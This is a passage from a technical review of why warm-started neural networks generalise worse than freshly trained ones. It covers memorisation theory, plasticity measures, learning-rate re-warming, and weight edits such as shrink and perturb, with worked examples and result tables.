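So a warm start on all the data begins almost like fine-tuning on only the new data. The old examples serve mainly to prevent forgetting. If the network starts to get them wrong, their gradients grow again and correct it, but they contribute little to anything the network learns from then on.

Ash and Adams compare this to training on several tasks at once, where uneven gradients are known to cause trouble. They also found that starting weights that evened out the gradients tended to close more of the gap, and their own remedy, shrink and perturb, evens them out. Evening out the gradients doesn't seem to be enough, though. Adding a lot of random noise to the weights also does this, but it made training far slower and still left the network slightly behind. This explanation also covers only which examples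 steer the second round, not why a network steered by the new ones should generalise worse.

### Learning features or memorising examples

Shin and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of learning. In their model, a network can lower the loss on a training picture either by learning a feature that recurs across a class, such as a cat's face, or by memorising noise, meaning details peculiar to that picture, such as the grass behind the cat. Only features help with new pictures. A feature's effect on the weights adds up over all the pictures that contain it, while each picture's noise has a strong effect but only from that one picture. The network therefore learns common features but memorises noise instead of learning rare ones.

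They turn this into a rule that the model follows in each round:

1. Among the training examples that the model does not yet fit, count how many carry each unlearned feature, and pick the most common one.
2. If at least γ of those examples carry the feature, the model learns it. The threshold γ stands for the strength of the noise.
3. An example counts as fitted once the model has learned at least τ of its features. It then has zero gradient and drops out of the counts.
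4. When the most common remaining feature falls short of γ, the model memorises every example it still doesn't fit. These drop out as well.

The model classifies a test example correctly if it has learned at least τ of the example's features, and otherwise guesses at random. A warm-started model keeps the features it learned and the examples it memorised in earlier rounds, while a model trained from scratch starts with neither.

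Suppose each chunk of data contains 100 cat pictures. Ears are visible in 70 of them, and the other 30 show only whiskers. One learned feature is enough to fit a picture (τ = 1), and the model learns a feature only if at least 40 unfitted pictures contain it (γ = 40). On the first chunk, the model learns ears, which fits 70 pictures. The remaining 30 are too few for it to learn whiskers, so it memorises them.

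| Chunks so far | Warm start: unfitted whisker pictures | Result | From scratch: unfitted whisker pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Memorises them | 30 | Memorises them |
| 2 | 30 | Memorises them | 60 | Learns whiskers |
| 3 | 30 | Memorises them | 90 | Learns whiskers |

When the second chunk arrives, the warm-started model still has the first 30 whisker pictures in its training set, but it has memorised them, so they no longer affect its training. The 30 new ones are too few to teach it the feature, so it memorises them too. The same happens with every later chunk, and it never learns whiskers. A model trained from scratch on both chunks starts with all 60 whisker pictures unfitted, which is enough for it to learn the feature. If there are ten classes and the other nine follow the same pattern, the warm-started model gets 70 per cent of test images right and guesses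 the rest. A tenth of those guesses are correct, so its accuracy is 73 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the model trained from scratch.

The warm start needs less training. Shin and colleagues measure the amount of training by the number of unfitted examples at the start of each round. Over two rounds, that is 100 + 30 = 130 cat pictures for the warm start and 100 + 200 = 300 for training from scratch.

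Their theorem is the general version of this example. After the first chunk, both models have learned the same features. In every later round, the warm-started model is at most as accurate as the one trained from scratch, and its total training cost is always lower. It is strictly less accurate once the number of chunks J satisfies

J > γ / (δn)

where n is the number of examples in a chunk and δ is the share of them that carry the most common unlearned feature and that the first round's features don't fit. In the example δn is 30, so the gap opens at J = 2. With a threshold of 100 it would open at the fourth chunk.

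The proof is similar to the example. Learning stopped in the first round because no remaining feature reached γ. Each new chunk has the same number of carriers as the first, so the remaining features still fall short of γ. Training from scratch combines the carriers in all J chunks, so these features can reach it.

To prove the theorem, Shin and colleagues assume that every chunk contains exactly the same number of examples with each combination of features, so that chunks differ only in their noise. Real streams, even stationary ones, are not this uniform. They also assume that no two features of a class tie in the counts. This fixes the order in which the network learns features, and they say they could relax it. Each class must also have at least τ − 1 features that are common enough to learn from one chunk and at least one that is not. The last condition matters most in practice. If the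 first chunk is large enough for the network to learn every useful feature, training on it before the rest arrives does no harm. In the example, a first chunk of 140 cat pictures would have included 42 with only whiskers, enough for the network to learn that feature at once. This fits the finding that the gap narrows as the first portion grows.

Real networks don't follow the rule strictly, and warm-started ones do improve as data arrives. When Shin and colleagues simulated chunks whose feature counts varied at random, the warm-started model learned new features over 50 rounds, though more slowly than the model trained from scratch. In real training on CIFAR-10, they found that a warm-started ResNet kept its accuracy on old images during the first few epochs of a new round, so the old examples kept small gradients, as the rule requires.

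In their most direct test, Shin and colleagues varied the length of the first round of training. They trained a perceptron and a ResNet-18 on half of CIFAR-10 for different numbers of epochs, then on all of it for 300 more, with ten random seeds for each network. Stopping the first round early did no harm. Test accuracy began to fall only when the network had reached about 50 per cent accuracy on the first half, and it fell further with longer pre-training. Results were similar on ImageNet-1k, a large collection with 1,000 categories, where 30 epochs on the first portion did not hurt and the decline was clearest beyond 50. They conclude that networks learn general features early and memorise afterwards, so the harm comes from the later phase.

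This seems to contradict Ash and Adams, who found damage after only a few epochs. The settings differed, but a simpler explanation may be that Ash and Adams saved weights only every five epochs, so they could easily have missed a short safe period. In the ResNet runs of Shin and colleagues, the whole decline took place within ten epochs. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation, because longer training changes other things that could contribute, such as how far the weights have moved.

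The random-label experiment of Liu and colleagues is harder for the theory to explain. When the true labels return, nearly every memorised example suddenly has the wrong answer and a large gradient. Under the theory, the network should then learn features about as well as a fresh one. Shin and colleagues use this argument to explain a 2020 result from Igl and colleagues, in which pre-training on random labels hurt less than pre-training on a small, correctly labelled subset. But in the experiment of Liu and colleagues, plain SGD lost almost 29 points. Small gradients on old examples can't be the cause, and neither can an imbalance between old and new examples, since nearly all of them are equally wrong. The tendency to stop at the nearest weights that fit the data is a better candidate, and it may well operate in ordinary warm starts too, alongside memorisation.

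The theory also implies that no choice of starting weights can beat training from scratch. Even an ideal method that keeps all the features and forgets all the noise only equals it. DASH, the method that Shin and colleagues derived from the theory, beat training from scratch in most of their tests without augmentation. They attribute this to a difference between the theory, in which a network either learns a feature or doesn't, and real training, where it can learn the same feature more or less strongly.

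### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

Shin and colleagues' rule takes for granted that the network can always fit its training data. For other networks that is exactly what goes wrong. In experiments that give a network one set of random labels after another to memorise, some networks gradually lose the ability to lower their training loss at all. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure this ability, often called trainability, by the share of the loss that k further training steps remove:

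gain = (loss before − loss after k steps) / loss before

The gain is the drop in loss divided by the starting loss, so networks at different stages of training can be compared. A network whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 has a gain of 0.75, and so does one whose loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

A warm-started network that generalises worse than a fresh one still typically reaches full training accuracy, often in fewer steps, but it has lost the ability to turn new data into better predictions on unseen examples. *Plasticity* covers both the ability to fit new data and the ability to generalise from it, so readers have to check which one the researchers measured. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) examined the Ash and Adams gap under smooth changes of data and several rounds of pre-training. It argues that researchers on continual learning had generally not tracked this loss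 of generalisation.

The two failures also respond to different treatments. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), Lee, Cho and colleagues first trained networks on between 10 and 100 per cent of a dataset, with up to half of the labels replaced at random, and then on the whole dataset with correct labels. They used more epochs for the smaller subsets to keep the number of weight updates comparable. The warm-started networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy in every case, but their test accuracy was worse after smaller subsets and after noisier labels, and worst after both.

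In the harshest condition, 10 per cent of the data with half the labels wrong, Lee and colleagues tried four existing methods for preserving trainability, one of which reinitialises inactive units. The methods made the training loss fall faster, but none improved accuracy on unseen images. Augmentation and a penalty on squared weights did improve it, but did not close the gap. Lee and colleagues conclude that modern networks generally keep their ability to fit data after a warm start, and that difficulty fitting occurs mostly in small networks after prolonged training.

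Experiments that switch abruptly between tasks probably make the fitting problem look more common than it is. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* notes that most experiments do this, and found that the loss of plasticity was less severe when tasks changed gradually.

### Dead units, feature rank and curvature

It would be useful to detect either failure from the network itself, without a long training run. *FIRE* (2026) lists the main proposed signs: units that rarely respond, drift in the inputs that units receive, a fall in the rank of the features, and weights that keep growing. Another is curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends around the current weights.

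A dead unit outputs zero for every input. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, a dead unit also gets no gradient, so it can't recover through ordinary training. Dead units are associated with poor results on some data streams that shift over time. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with its classes arriving in stages and varied how strongly units respond to negative inputs. When that response was close to zero, about 45 per cent of units were inactive. Across their runs, inactivity had a moderate negative correlation with accuracy (−0.51). Accuracy in this test also reflects forgetting, so inactive units may explain only part of the lower accuracy.

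On stationary data, however, Shin and colleagues found no dead units anywhere in a warm-started ResNet-18 as CIFAR-10 arrived in chunks. The network still performed worse than one trained from scratch, so reviving dead units could not have closed the gap.

Feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions that the features of a set of inputs span. A low rank means the last hidden layer represents many inputs in nearly the same way, which should make them hard to tell apart. But Lee and colleagues found no consistent relationship between test accuracy and feature rank, weight size, or the share of active units.

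Wang and colleagues go further and prove that even a high rank doesn't guarantee that a network can fit its data. Their example is a two-layer ReLU network with output weights of zero and n training inputs. Its features have a rank of n − 2, almost the maximum. The target is 0 for all the inputs except two, where it is +1 and −1, and every hidden unit outputs zero for those two inputs. The network already gives the right answer, 0, for the other inputs, so they produce no gradient. The remaining two produce none either, because no active unit connects them to the output. Training therefore never changes the network, whereas a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights would remove nearly all of the loss in one step. Wang and colleagues constructed this example and don't suggest that real training leads to it, but it shows a basic weakness of rank, which doesn't take the labels into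 account even though they affect whether a network can learn a task.

Curvature is a better indicator of failure in some cases. In Lillo and Cheney's experiments, accuracy also fell when units responded to negative inputs almost as strongly as to positive ones. Very few units were dead in those runs, but the curvature rose in sharp spikes. This suggests that a network can fail on a shifting data stream in at least two separate ways, so a single indicator will miss one of them.

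Curvature is harder to interpret as a sign of poor generalisation. Many researchers associate flat minima with good generalisation, and the networks that Achille and colleagues harmed with blurred images ended up in sharper minima. But the final accuracy of these networks was mostly settled early in training, long before they reached those minima. Achille and colleagues therefore suspect that the sharpness is a by-product of the harm rather than its cause.

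Wang and colleagues propose an indicator called optimisation readiness, which combines the strength of the gradient on the new task with its consistency across minibatches. Unlike rank, it uses the labels. In two standard tests, it predicted which saved versions of a network would make more progress in later training more reliably than measures that ignore labels, even with a small fraction of the data. However, it measures how readily a network can fit its training data, and a warm-started network that reaches 100 per cent training accuracy in a ninth of the usual steps already does so readily.

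## Choosing the learning rate and training recipe

The low learning rate in most of Ash and Adams's runs may explain part of the gap they measured, so a warm start could work at a higher rate. Raising the rate is also easy to try, because it can be done without first modifying the stored weights or the data. But the effect of a given rate depends on the size of the network's weights, so the same rate can have different effects in the first and second rounds.

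### The effective learning rate

The usual measure of the size of a set of weights is the norm, ‖w‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. The effective learning rate is the size of an update relative to the size of the weights it changes. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, define it as follows:

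- for SGD, effective rate = η / ‖w‖²
- for Adam, effective rate = η / ‖w‖

The formulas are exact for a scale-invariant network, one whose output stays the same when all its weights grow or shrink by the same factor. Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size, give most of the weights in a ResNet this property.

If the weights of such a network double, the loss stays the same, but the gradient halves because the weights must now move twice as far to change the loss by a given amount. An SGD step is then half as long and acts on weights twice as large, so the effective rate falls to a quarter. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the effective rate is 0.001 at a weight norm of 10 and 0.00025 at a norm of 20, and a developer would have to raise the learning rate to 0.4 to restore it. Adam divides the gradient by the gradient's recent size, so its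 steps stay about the same length and doubling the norm only halves its effective rate.

Norms tend to grow during training. In a scale-invariant network, moving the weights straight outward changes nothing, so the gradient always points at right angles to them. By Pythagoras's theorem, each SGD step then makes the norm larger:

(new norm)² = (old norm)² + (step length)²

A step of length 1 increases a weight norm of 10 to about 10.05, and 300 such steps increase it to 20. A network that has finished one round of training may therefore start the next at a lower effective learning rate than a fresh network would, even if the developer uses the same η for both. A penalty on squared weights works against this growth.

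The formulas are approximations for networks that are only partly scale-invariant. Lyle and colleagues note that even in these networks, larger norms are associated with a weaker response to updates and a loss of plasticity.

### How a small rate keeps the old solution

Suppose a network has settled in a valley of the loss, and along one direction the loss is ½cw², where w is the distance from the bottom and c is the curvature. The gradient is cw, so one step of gradient descent turns w into

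(1 − ηc) × w

If ηc is below 2, w shrinks towards zero and the network stays in the valley, but if ηc is above 2, each step lands further from the bottom. In a narrow valley with c = 10, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies w by 0.9 at every step, so the network settles. A rate of 0.25 multiplies w by −1.5, taking it from 1 to −1.5 to 2.25, and the network leaves. In a wide valley with c = 2, the same rate multiplies w by 0.5, so the network settles. A high rate therefore keeps the network out of narrow valleys and leaves only wide ones, which many researchers associate with better generalisation.

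Weight growth makes it harder for the network to leave a narrow valley. When the norm of a scale-invariant network doubles, the loss landscape around it becomes twice as wide, and the curvature of the narrow valley falls from 10 to 2.5. At a learning rate of 0.25, each step now multiplies w by 0.375, so the network stays in the valley, although the same rate would have driven it out earlier in training.

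*A study on the plasticity of neural networks* uses this picture to offer a conjecture about the cause of the warm-start gap. Training begins with an exploration phase, in which large, noisy steps carry the weights from one basin to another until a wide one traps them. In the refinement phase that follows, the weights move to the bottom of that basin. The noise comes partly from minibatches and partly from irrelevant details in the images, such as backgrounds. A network that has already trained on half the data has learned to ignore many of those details, so its steps are less noisy, it explores less, and it settles in a narrower minimum. The researchers tested this conjecture mainly by raising the learning rate.

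### Raising the rate for the second round

They repeated the halves experiment with a ResNet-18, keeping the learning rate constant within each round. Making the rate ten times larger in the second round reduced the gap substantially but didn't close it. They suggest the rest of the gap may remain because a high constant rate gives the network no refinement phase.

Other changes to the recipe did not remove the gap. It appeared with SGD, with or without momentum, and with Adam and RMSprop, which both adapt the step size. It also appeared in much deeper and wider networks. Stopping the first round early left little room to avoid the gap. With Adam, five to ten epochs on half the data were enough to open one, before the network had fitted that half completely.

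Pawlak trained a ResNet-18 using SGD with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3 per cent per epoch. Under that schedule, a network that spends 140 epochs on its first 1,000 images starts the second round at about 0.0014, so it never trains on the new data at a high rate. Resetting the rate to 0.1 when the full dataset arrived closed the accuracy gap with retraining from scratch. Higher restart rates generally gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs made the gap wider than not restarting, because it lowered the rate from the roughly 0.054 or 0.030 that the schedule had reached.

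The same reset considerably reduced, but did not eliminate, the damage from early training on blurred images. This suggests that warm starts on a random subset are the easier case, since the early images are not blurred.

### Re-warming with the weights held to a fixed size

Re-warming means raising the learning rate again when new data arrives and then lowering it. In a network whose weights have grown, raising η back to its old value does not restore the old effective rate, so Lyle and colleagues also control the norm. They put a normalisation layer before each nonlinearity (the step that decides how strongly a unit responds), and then train as follows:

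1. Take an ordinary training step on a minibatch.
2. Rescale each layer's weights to the norm they had at the start of training. If the norm was 10 and has grown to 10.5, this multiplies the weights by 10/10.5, or about 0.95. Doing it only every few steps saves some computation.
3. Check whether the data has changed. The simplest way is to follow a fixed timetable. The adaptive way is to watch the training loss with CUSUM, a method from 1954 that adds up how far a quantity has drifted from its expected level and signals a change when the total passes a threshold.
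4. If there is a change, return the learning rate to the top of its schedule.
5. Lower the rate gradually until the next change.

The normalisation layers cancel the effect of step 2's rescaling on the network's output, except in the last layer. Because the weight norm stays fixed, the effective learning rate depends only on the schedule. CUSUM can signal a change when new data arrives even if the stream is stationary, because a network that has fitted its old examples has a higher loss on examples it wasn't trained on.

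Lyle and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a smaller one. Each network trained for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images and then for 70 epochs on all of them, with five random seeds per condition. In the 100 per cent condition no data arrives late, so its accuracy is the best that re-warming could be expected to reach. With the norm controlled, the networks reached the same final accuracy whatever share of the images they began with. Networks with the same learning-rate cycles but unconstrained weights did noticeably worse.

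To see why, they measured how much the networks' internal features changed, by tracking which units each image activated and which images the networks represented as similar. Both kinds of network received updates of similar length in the second round, but the features of the unconstrained networks changed much less, as the formulas predict for larger weights.

They also removed parts of the CUSUM version one at a time. Removing either the norm control or the change detector lowered accuracy. The worst result came from unconstrained weights and a single learning rate schedule that declined through both rounds.

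The timing of re-warming was flexible. The gap still closed when the learning rate went through five cycles on a fixed schedule, with the new images arriving halfway through the third. Lyle and colleagues advise leaving time for at least one full cycle after the data arrives.

They also varied the rate between layers. Cutting the last layer's rate to a tenth made no noticeable difference as long as the feature layers kept theirs. Under some of these layer-by-layer settings, the gap closed only when the top rate was higher in the second round than in the first. A top rate ten times the original gave the smallest gaps, which agrees with the tenfold increase in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*.

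Another of their experiments shows that an increase in the learning rate can be too small to work. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a fifth of all sums x + y modulo 117. Such a network memorises its training sums within about a thousand steps but may answer new sums correctly only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Raising the rate to 0.01 made the network generalise whenever they tried it, even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate. Raising it to 0.001 changed the features very little, and the network did not generalise.

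### Side effects of a high rate

Accuracy usually falls when the learning rate goes up and recovers as it comes down. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a search system based on a language model, reports that the share of top results that were right fell 4.6 points at the start of one re-warmed round and 3.6 at the start of the next. A developer who re-warms a deployed model therefore has to keep the old version in service until the new round finishes.

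High rates can also make training unstable. Lyle and colleagues repeatedly re-warmed the rate while training programs to play Atari games by trial and error, where a program's own behaviour keeps changing its training data. This helped in several games but caused instability in others, including Seaquest and Wizard of Wor. Scores became more reliable when they re-warmed the rate ten times early in training and then kept it low.

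Pawlak corrupted the early images of only some CIFAR-10 classes and then trained on clean images of all ten. The network often mistook images from the clean classes for the corrupted ones, even though overall accuracy could remain high. Pawlak found that changing the learning rate had less effect on this kind of damage, so a developer who re-warms after a flawed chunk should check accuracy class by class.

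### Does the gap exist under ordinary practice?

Image classifiers are normally trained with augmentation, a penalty on squared weights, and a learning rate that starts high and ends near zero. Many experiments that show a large gap between warm and cold starts leave out one or more of these. *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* raises this objection, mainly about augmentation, and concludes that a warm start generalises as well as a cold one under standard training schemes. Its experiments cover networks trained from scratch, fine-tuned pre-trained networks, and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.

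A learning-rate schedule alone does not seem to be enough. In one test, Ash and Adams used the standard schedule for image networks. They started a ResNet on 100 CIFAR-10 images, added 10,000 at a time, and trained it with SGD for 350 epochs. The warm-started network still did worse than the fresh one. This is a severe test, because the gap grows as the first chunk shrinks, and 100 images is a very small first chunk. But the unconstrained networks in Lyle and colleagues' experiments also lost accuracy, even though their learning rate rose and fell.

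A reset was enough for Pawlak's networks, which were trained with a schedule and a weight penalty. A plausible reason is that the penalty kept the weight norm from growing and so partly replaced the rescaling step. Lyle and colleagues saw a similar trade on the modular sums, where a stronger penalty could make up for a lower learning rate. However, no experiment has isolated this explanation for the warm-start gap, and Ash and Adams still found a large gap when they combined a strong penalty with a learning rate of 0.001.

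Augmentation should help because it changes each image slightly on every pass. The network then cannot fit the old examples as exactly, so they keep contributing to the gradient. The changes also add noise, which *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* lists as a source of exploration. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which augmentation or a weight penalty made no difference to final accuracy if it was introduced only after the first phase of training. It is therefore probably best to use augmentation from the first chunk of data onward.

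The results of Shin and colleagues are the hardest to fit into either camp. On CIFAR-10, their warm-started network was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the fresh one without augmentation or a schedule, and 0.4 points less accurate with a standard recipe. The standard recipe removed nearly nine-tenths of that gap, but the relative difference in errors shrank much less. The warm-started network made about 12 per cent more errors than the fresh one under the bare recipe and about 8 per cent more under the standard one. Whether the remaining gap counts as "no loss" depends on the application and on how much accuracy varies between random seeds.

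The number of updates may matter as well. Pawlak tested a single update, as did Lyle and colleagues, but a deployed model goes through many. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* split the data into more rounds and found that final accuracy fell further with each extra split, and fell more when the chunks differed in their mix of classes. Those runs used a constant learning rate, so they don't show that a good recipe would also lose accuracy over many rounds, but the single-update results can't rule that out.

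Poor early data can also bring the gap back. In the harshest test by Lee and colleagues, where the first chunk was small and half its labels were wrong, augmentation and a weight penalty did not close the gap. With clean labels, a reasonably large first chunk and the full recipe, the remaining gap looks small and may be zero. The large gaps come from low fixed learning rates, missing augmentation, tiny first chunks or bad labels.

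A better recipe can also raise accuracy while barely narrowing the gap between warm-started and fresh networks. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) tests dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, on a ResNet-18 trained for 1,000 epochs on a tenth of the data and then on all of it. Dropout raised the warm-started network's accuracy by 10.9 points and a fresh network's by 10.1, so it narrowed the gap by less than a point. Comparing only the warm-started networks with and without dropout would therefore overstate how much dropout closes the gap. The fair comparison is with a fresh network trained on the same recipe.

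### Matching accuracy without saving compute

Re-warming is worthwhile only if the second round takes less compute than training from scratch. The table shows the results of the four experiments that changed the learning rate.

| Experiment | Change in the second round | Accuracy | Length of the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams | Rates of 0.001 to 0.1, minibatches of 16 to 128 | The best settings matched a fresh network | About the same training time as a fresh network |
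| *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* | Constant rate ten times higher | Much smaller gap | A fixed 500 epochs on all the data in the standard set-up |
| Pawlak | Rate back to 0.1, then falling | Matched a fresh network | 160 epochs on all the data, as long as a full run on clean images |
| Lyle and colleagues | Rate back to its peak, norm held fixed | Matched networks that had all the data from the start | 70 epochs on all the data, as long as the first round |

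The last three experiments fixed the length of the second round in advance. They show that a warm-started network can recover its accuracy, but not that it can do so sooner than one trained from scratch. Reducing training time would require a shorter schedule.

Only Ash and Adams timed their runs. They tried all twelve combinations of four minibatch sizes and three learning rates, and allowed the settings to differ between the first round and the second. Each combination ran with three random seeds on identical hardware. The search covered two ways to make a network explore more, which are raising the learning rate and using smaller minibatches, whose gradients are noisier. The warm-started networks that matched fresh ones took about as long to train, not counting the first round or the search for good settings. That search can take longer than the training run itself.

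To find out why, Ash and Adams measured the correlation between each warm-started network's weights at the start and end of the second round. The correlation was low in the networks that generalised well, and accuracy tended to fall as it rose. They concluded that the networks that generalised well had in effect forgotten the first round, which would explain why they needed as long to train as a fresh network. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, showed no such pattern.

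The Atari experiments of Lyle and colleagues offer some evidence that a learning rate high enough to close the gap doesn't always throw away the head start. Raising the learning rate again during training lowered programs' scores at first, as did resetting some or all of their weights, but the programs with the raised rate recovered faster and finished higher in most games. So a high rate can leave something useful in the weights, though these experiments don't show how much would survive in an image classifier. In the same games, a single schedule of declining rates did about as well as raising the rate repeatedly.

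## Choosing the starting weights

In Ash and Adams's search, tuning the learning rate and minibatch size closed the warm-start gap but saved no time. A developer can instead edit the weights once, after a new chunk of data arrives and before training resumes. A good edit removes whatever makes a warm-started network generalise worse but keeps enough of the earlier learning to save time.

### Shrink and perturb

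Ash and Adams proposed the simplest edit. Before each round, they multiply every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and add a small amount of random noise p:

new weight = λ × old weight + p

With λ = 1 and no noise, this is a plain warm start. The noise comes from another randomly initialised network, whose weights are multiplied by a small factor, often 0.01. Common initialisation schemes give different layers weights of different sizes, so this keeps the noise in proportion to each layer's initial weights.

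Shrinking the weights by multiplying them all by a positive factor λ below 1 never changes the predicted class if the network has ReLU units, no normalisation and no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its units' inputs). Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by λ multiplies its output by λ, so the first layer's output becomes λ times what it was. The second layer applies its own smaller weights to this smaller input, so its output becomes λ² times what it was. After L layers, the logits (the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities) are λ^L times their old values. The highest score stays the highest because every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

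The network becomes less confident. If it has three layers and λ is 0.4, the logits shrink to 0.4³ = 0.064 of their old size. The table shows an old example that the network has fitted and a new one that it gets wrong. There are two classes, and the first is correct for both examples.

| Example | Logits before | Probability of correct class | Logits after | Probability of correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
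| Old | (5, 0) | 0.993 | (0.32, 0) | 0.579 |
| New | (0, 1) | 0.269 | (0, 0.064) | 0.484 |

The gradient for the output weights is the error times the features. Before the weights are shrunk, the error on the new example is about 109 times the error on the old one (0.731 against 0.0067). Afterwards it is 1.2 times as large (0.516 against 0.421). The features shrink too, but by the same factor for both examples, so the old example now produces a gradient comparable to the new one's. The predicted class for each example does not change.

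The proof fails for a network with bias terms. A layer's bias is multiplied by λ, but the signal it is added to has already shrunk in earlier layers, so the bias has more influence than before. Even so, Ash and Adams found that a perceptron with bias terms lost accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6, and a ResNet only under extreme shrinking.

### Results across shrink factors

When CIFAR-10 arrived 1,000 images at a time, a ResNet-18 with λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01 matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch and took much less time to train. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than retraining and still took less time, though training slowed as λ fell. The noise sped up training and often improved accuracy. Ash and Adams saw the same general pattern on SVHN, with perceptrons, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. The pattern also held when they added a strong weight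 penalty. A penalty ten times larger would have kept the network from fitting its training data.

Simpler edits did not work. The table shows what happened when Ash and Adams added noise to a warm-started network without shrinking it.

| Starting weights | Test accuracy (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain warm start | 50.8 | 13.6 |
| Warm start plus noise of 0.0001 | 52.9 | 16.5 |
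| Warm start plus noise of 0.01 | 54.4 | 165.3 |
| New random weights | 55.2 | 34.0 |

Adding enough noise to the weights to recover most of the accuracy made training take almost five times as long as starting from scratch, because the noise damages the function the network has learned. Shrinking only the last layer worked no better than a plain warm start. This result is hard to reconcile with an explanation based only on gradients, because shrinking the last layer also lowers the network's confidence and makes the gradients of old examples larger again.

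Shrink and perturb may work partly by raising the effective learning rate again. Normalisation layers undo much of the shrinking inside a ResNet, so its logits fall by far less than the proof's formula gives. But shrinking the weights also makes each update larger relative to them. With λ = 0.4, the effective rate of a scale-invariant layer rises by a factor of 1/0.4 = 2.5 under Adam and 1/0.4² = 6.25 under SGD. Shrinking only the last layer does not change the effective rate of the feature layers, and Lyle and colleagues found that the feature layers are where a high rate matters. No experiment has separated this effect from that of the smaller logits.

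Ash and Adams also tested shrink and perturb when the second dataset came from a different source. They trained a ResNet-18 on one image collection and then on varying portions of another. When the second portion was small, a plain warm start often beat new random weights, which is the usual benefit of pre-training. As the portion grew, random weights often overtook the warm start, and for some dissimilar pairs of collections they were better at every size. The crossover point was hard to predict because it depended on both the model and the data. With λ = 0.3, shrink and perturb did at least as well as the better of the two at every size, so a developer facing a new domain would not have to guess which one to use.

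### How much of the old weights to keep

Several groups have since tuned λ, and their best values are mostly lower than 0.6. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues settled on 0.4 for every network and dataset they tried. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies the idea to initializing a larger language model from a smaller trained one, where values of about 0.2 to 0.4 worked best. Values near 1 left the larger model dominated by the smaller model's solution, and values near 0 discarded too much of what the smaller model had learned.

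| Experiment | Share of old weights kept | What was added |
|---|---|---|
| Ash and Adams, CIFAR-10 stream | 0.6 matched retraining, lower values beat it | New random network, scaled by 0.01 |
| Zaidi and colleagues, fixed datasets | 0.4 | New random network, scaled by 0.1 |
| Shin and colleagues, ResNet-18 streams | 0.3, but 0.05 on Tiny-ImageNet | Random noise of size 0.01 |
| Lee and colleagues, noisy first chunk | 0.2 | The network's original random weights, scaled by 0.8 |
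| *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* | 0.2 to 0.4 | Random noise that is smaller in wider networks |

These papers define λ differently. In Lee and colleagues' version, and in *FIRE*, which follows it, λ is the share taken from the original random weights, so a value of 0.8 multiplies the trained weights by only 0.2. This mixture also contains far more randomness than Ash and Adams's, so the argument about preserving the predicted class does not apply to it.

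The scale of the noise also matters. When Shin and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with λ at 0.3, final accuracy fell from 81.3 to 58.5 per cent. Ash and Adams had found 0.1 slightly better in some cases. The results probably differ because Shin and colleagues added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, whereas Ash and Adams scaled theirs to each layer. In a wide layer, individual weights are typically a few hundredths or smaller, so noise of 0.1 would be much larger than the weights themselves.

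### Resets, recycling and pulling weights back

Shrink and perturb lies between a plain warm start and a full reset, which replaces every weight with a new random one and is simply a cold start. Other methods replace only some of the weights or change them gradually:

- **Partial reset.** A head reset gives new random weights to the last layers and keeps the feature layers. Layer-wise re-initialisation does this repeatedly during training. It first resets everything after the first block of layers, then everything after the second, and so on, while rescaling the blocks it keeps to their original size.
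- **Neuron recycling.** The method ReDo divides each unit's average activity by the average for its layer. If the result is below a threshold, it gives the unit new incoming weights and sets the outgoing ones to zero, so that the revived unit has no effect on the output until training gives it one. Continual backpropagation instead ranks units by activity multiplied by the size of their outgoing weights. It replaces a small fraction of the least useful ones at a time and protects recently replaced units until they have had time to learn.
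- **L2 penalty toward the initial weights**, or L2-init. This adds a term to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the current weights W and the original random weights W₀:

loss + λ × ‖W − W₀‖²

L2-init pulls each weight towards its starting value, whereas an ordinary weight penalty pulls every weight towards zero. If a weight started at 0.3 and has grown to 0.9, L2-init pulls it back towards 0.3. L2-init acts at every training step, while a reset happens once.

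Lee and colleagues compared several of these on networks first trained on a tenth of the data with half the labels wrong, the harshest warm start they tested. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after training on the full, clean dataset. ViT-Tiny is a small transformer that processes an image as a series of patches, and VGG-16 is an older 16-layer image network with large final layers.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny | Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 |
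|---|---|---|---|
| Plain warm start | 70.4 | 44.2 | 11.5 |
| Neuron recycling (ReDo) | 68.2 | 44.5 | 11.8 |
| L2-init | 70.1 | 44.7 | 12.7 |
| Head reset | 69.3 | 44.5 | 17.7 |
| Shrink and perturb | 77.1 | 46.7 | 22.9 |
| New random weights | 83.5 | 50.0 | 43.9 |
| Shrink and perturb, augmentation and weight penalty | 91.0 | 53.6 | 37.6 |
| New random weights and augmentation | 92.4 | 55.5 | 46.3 |

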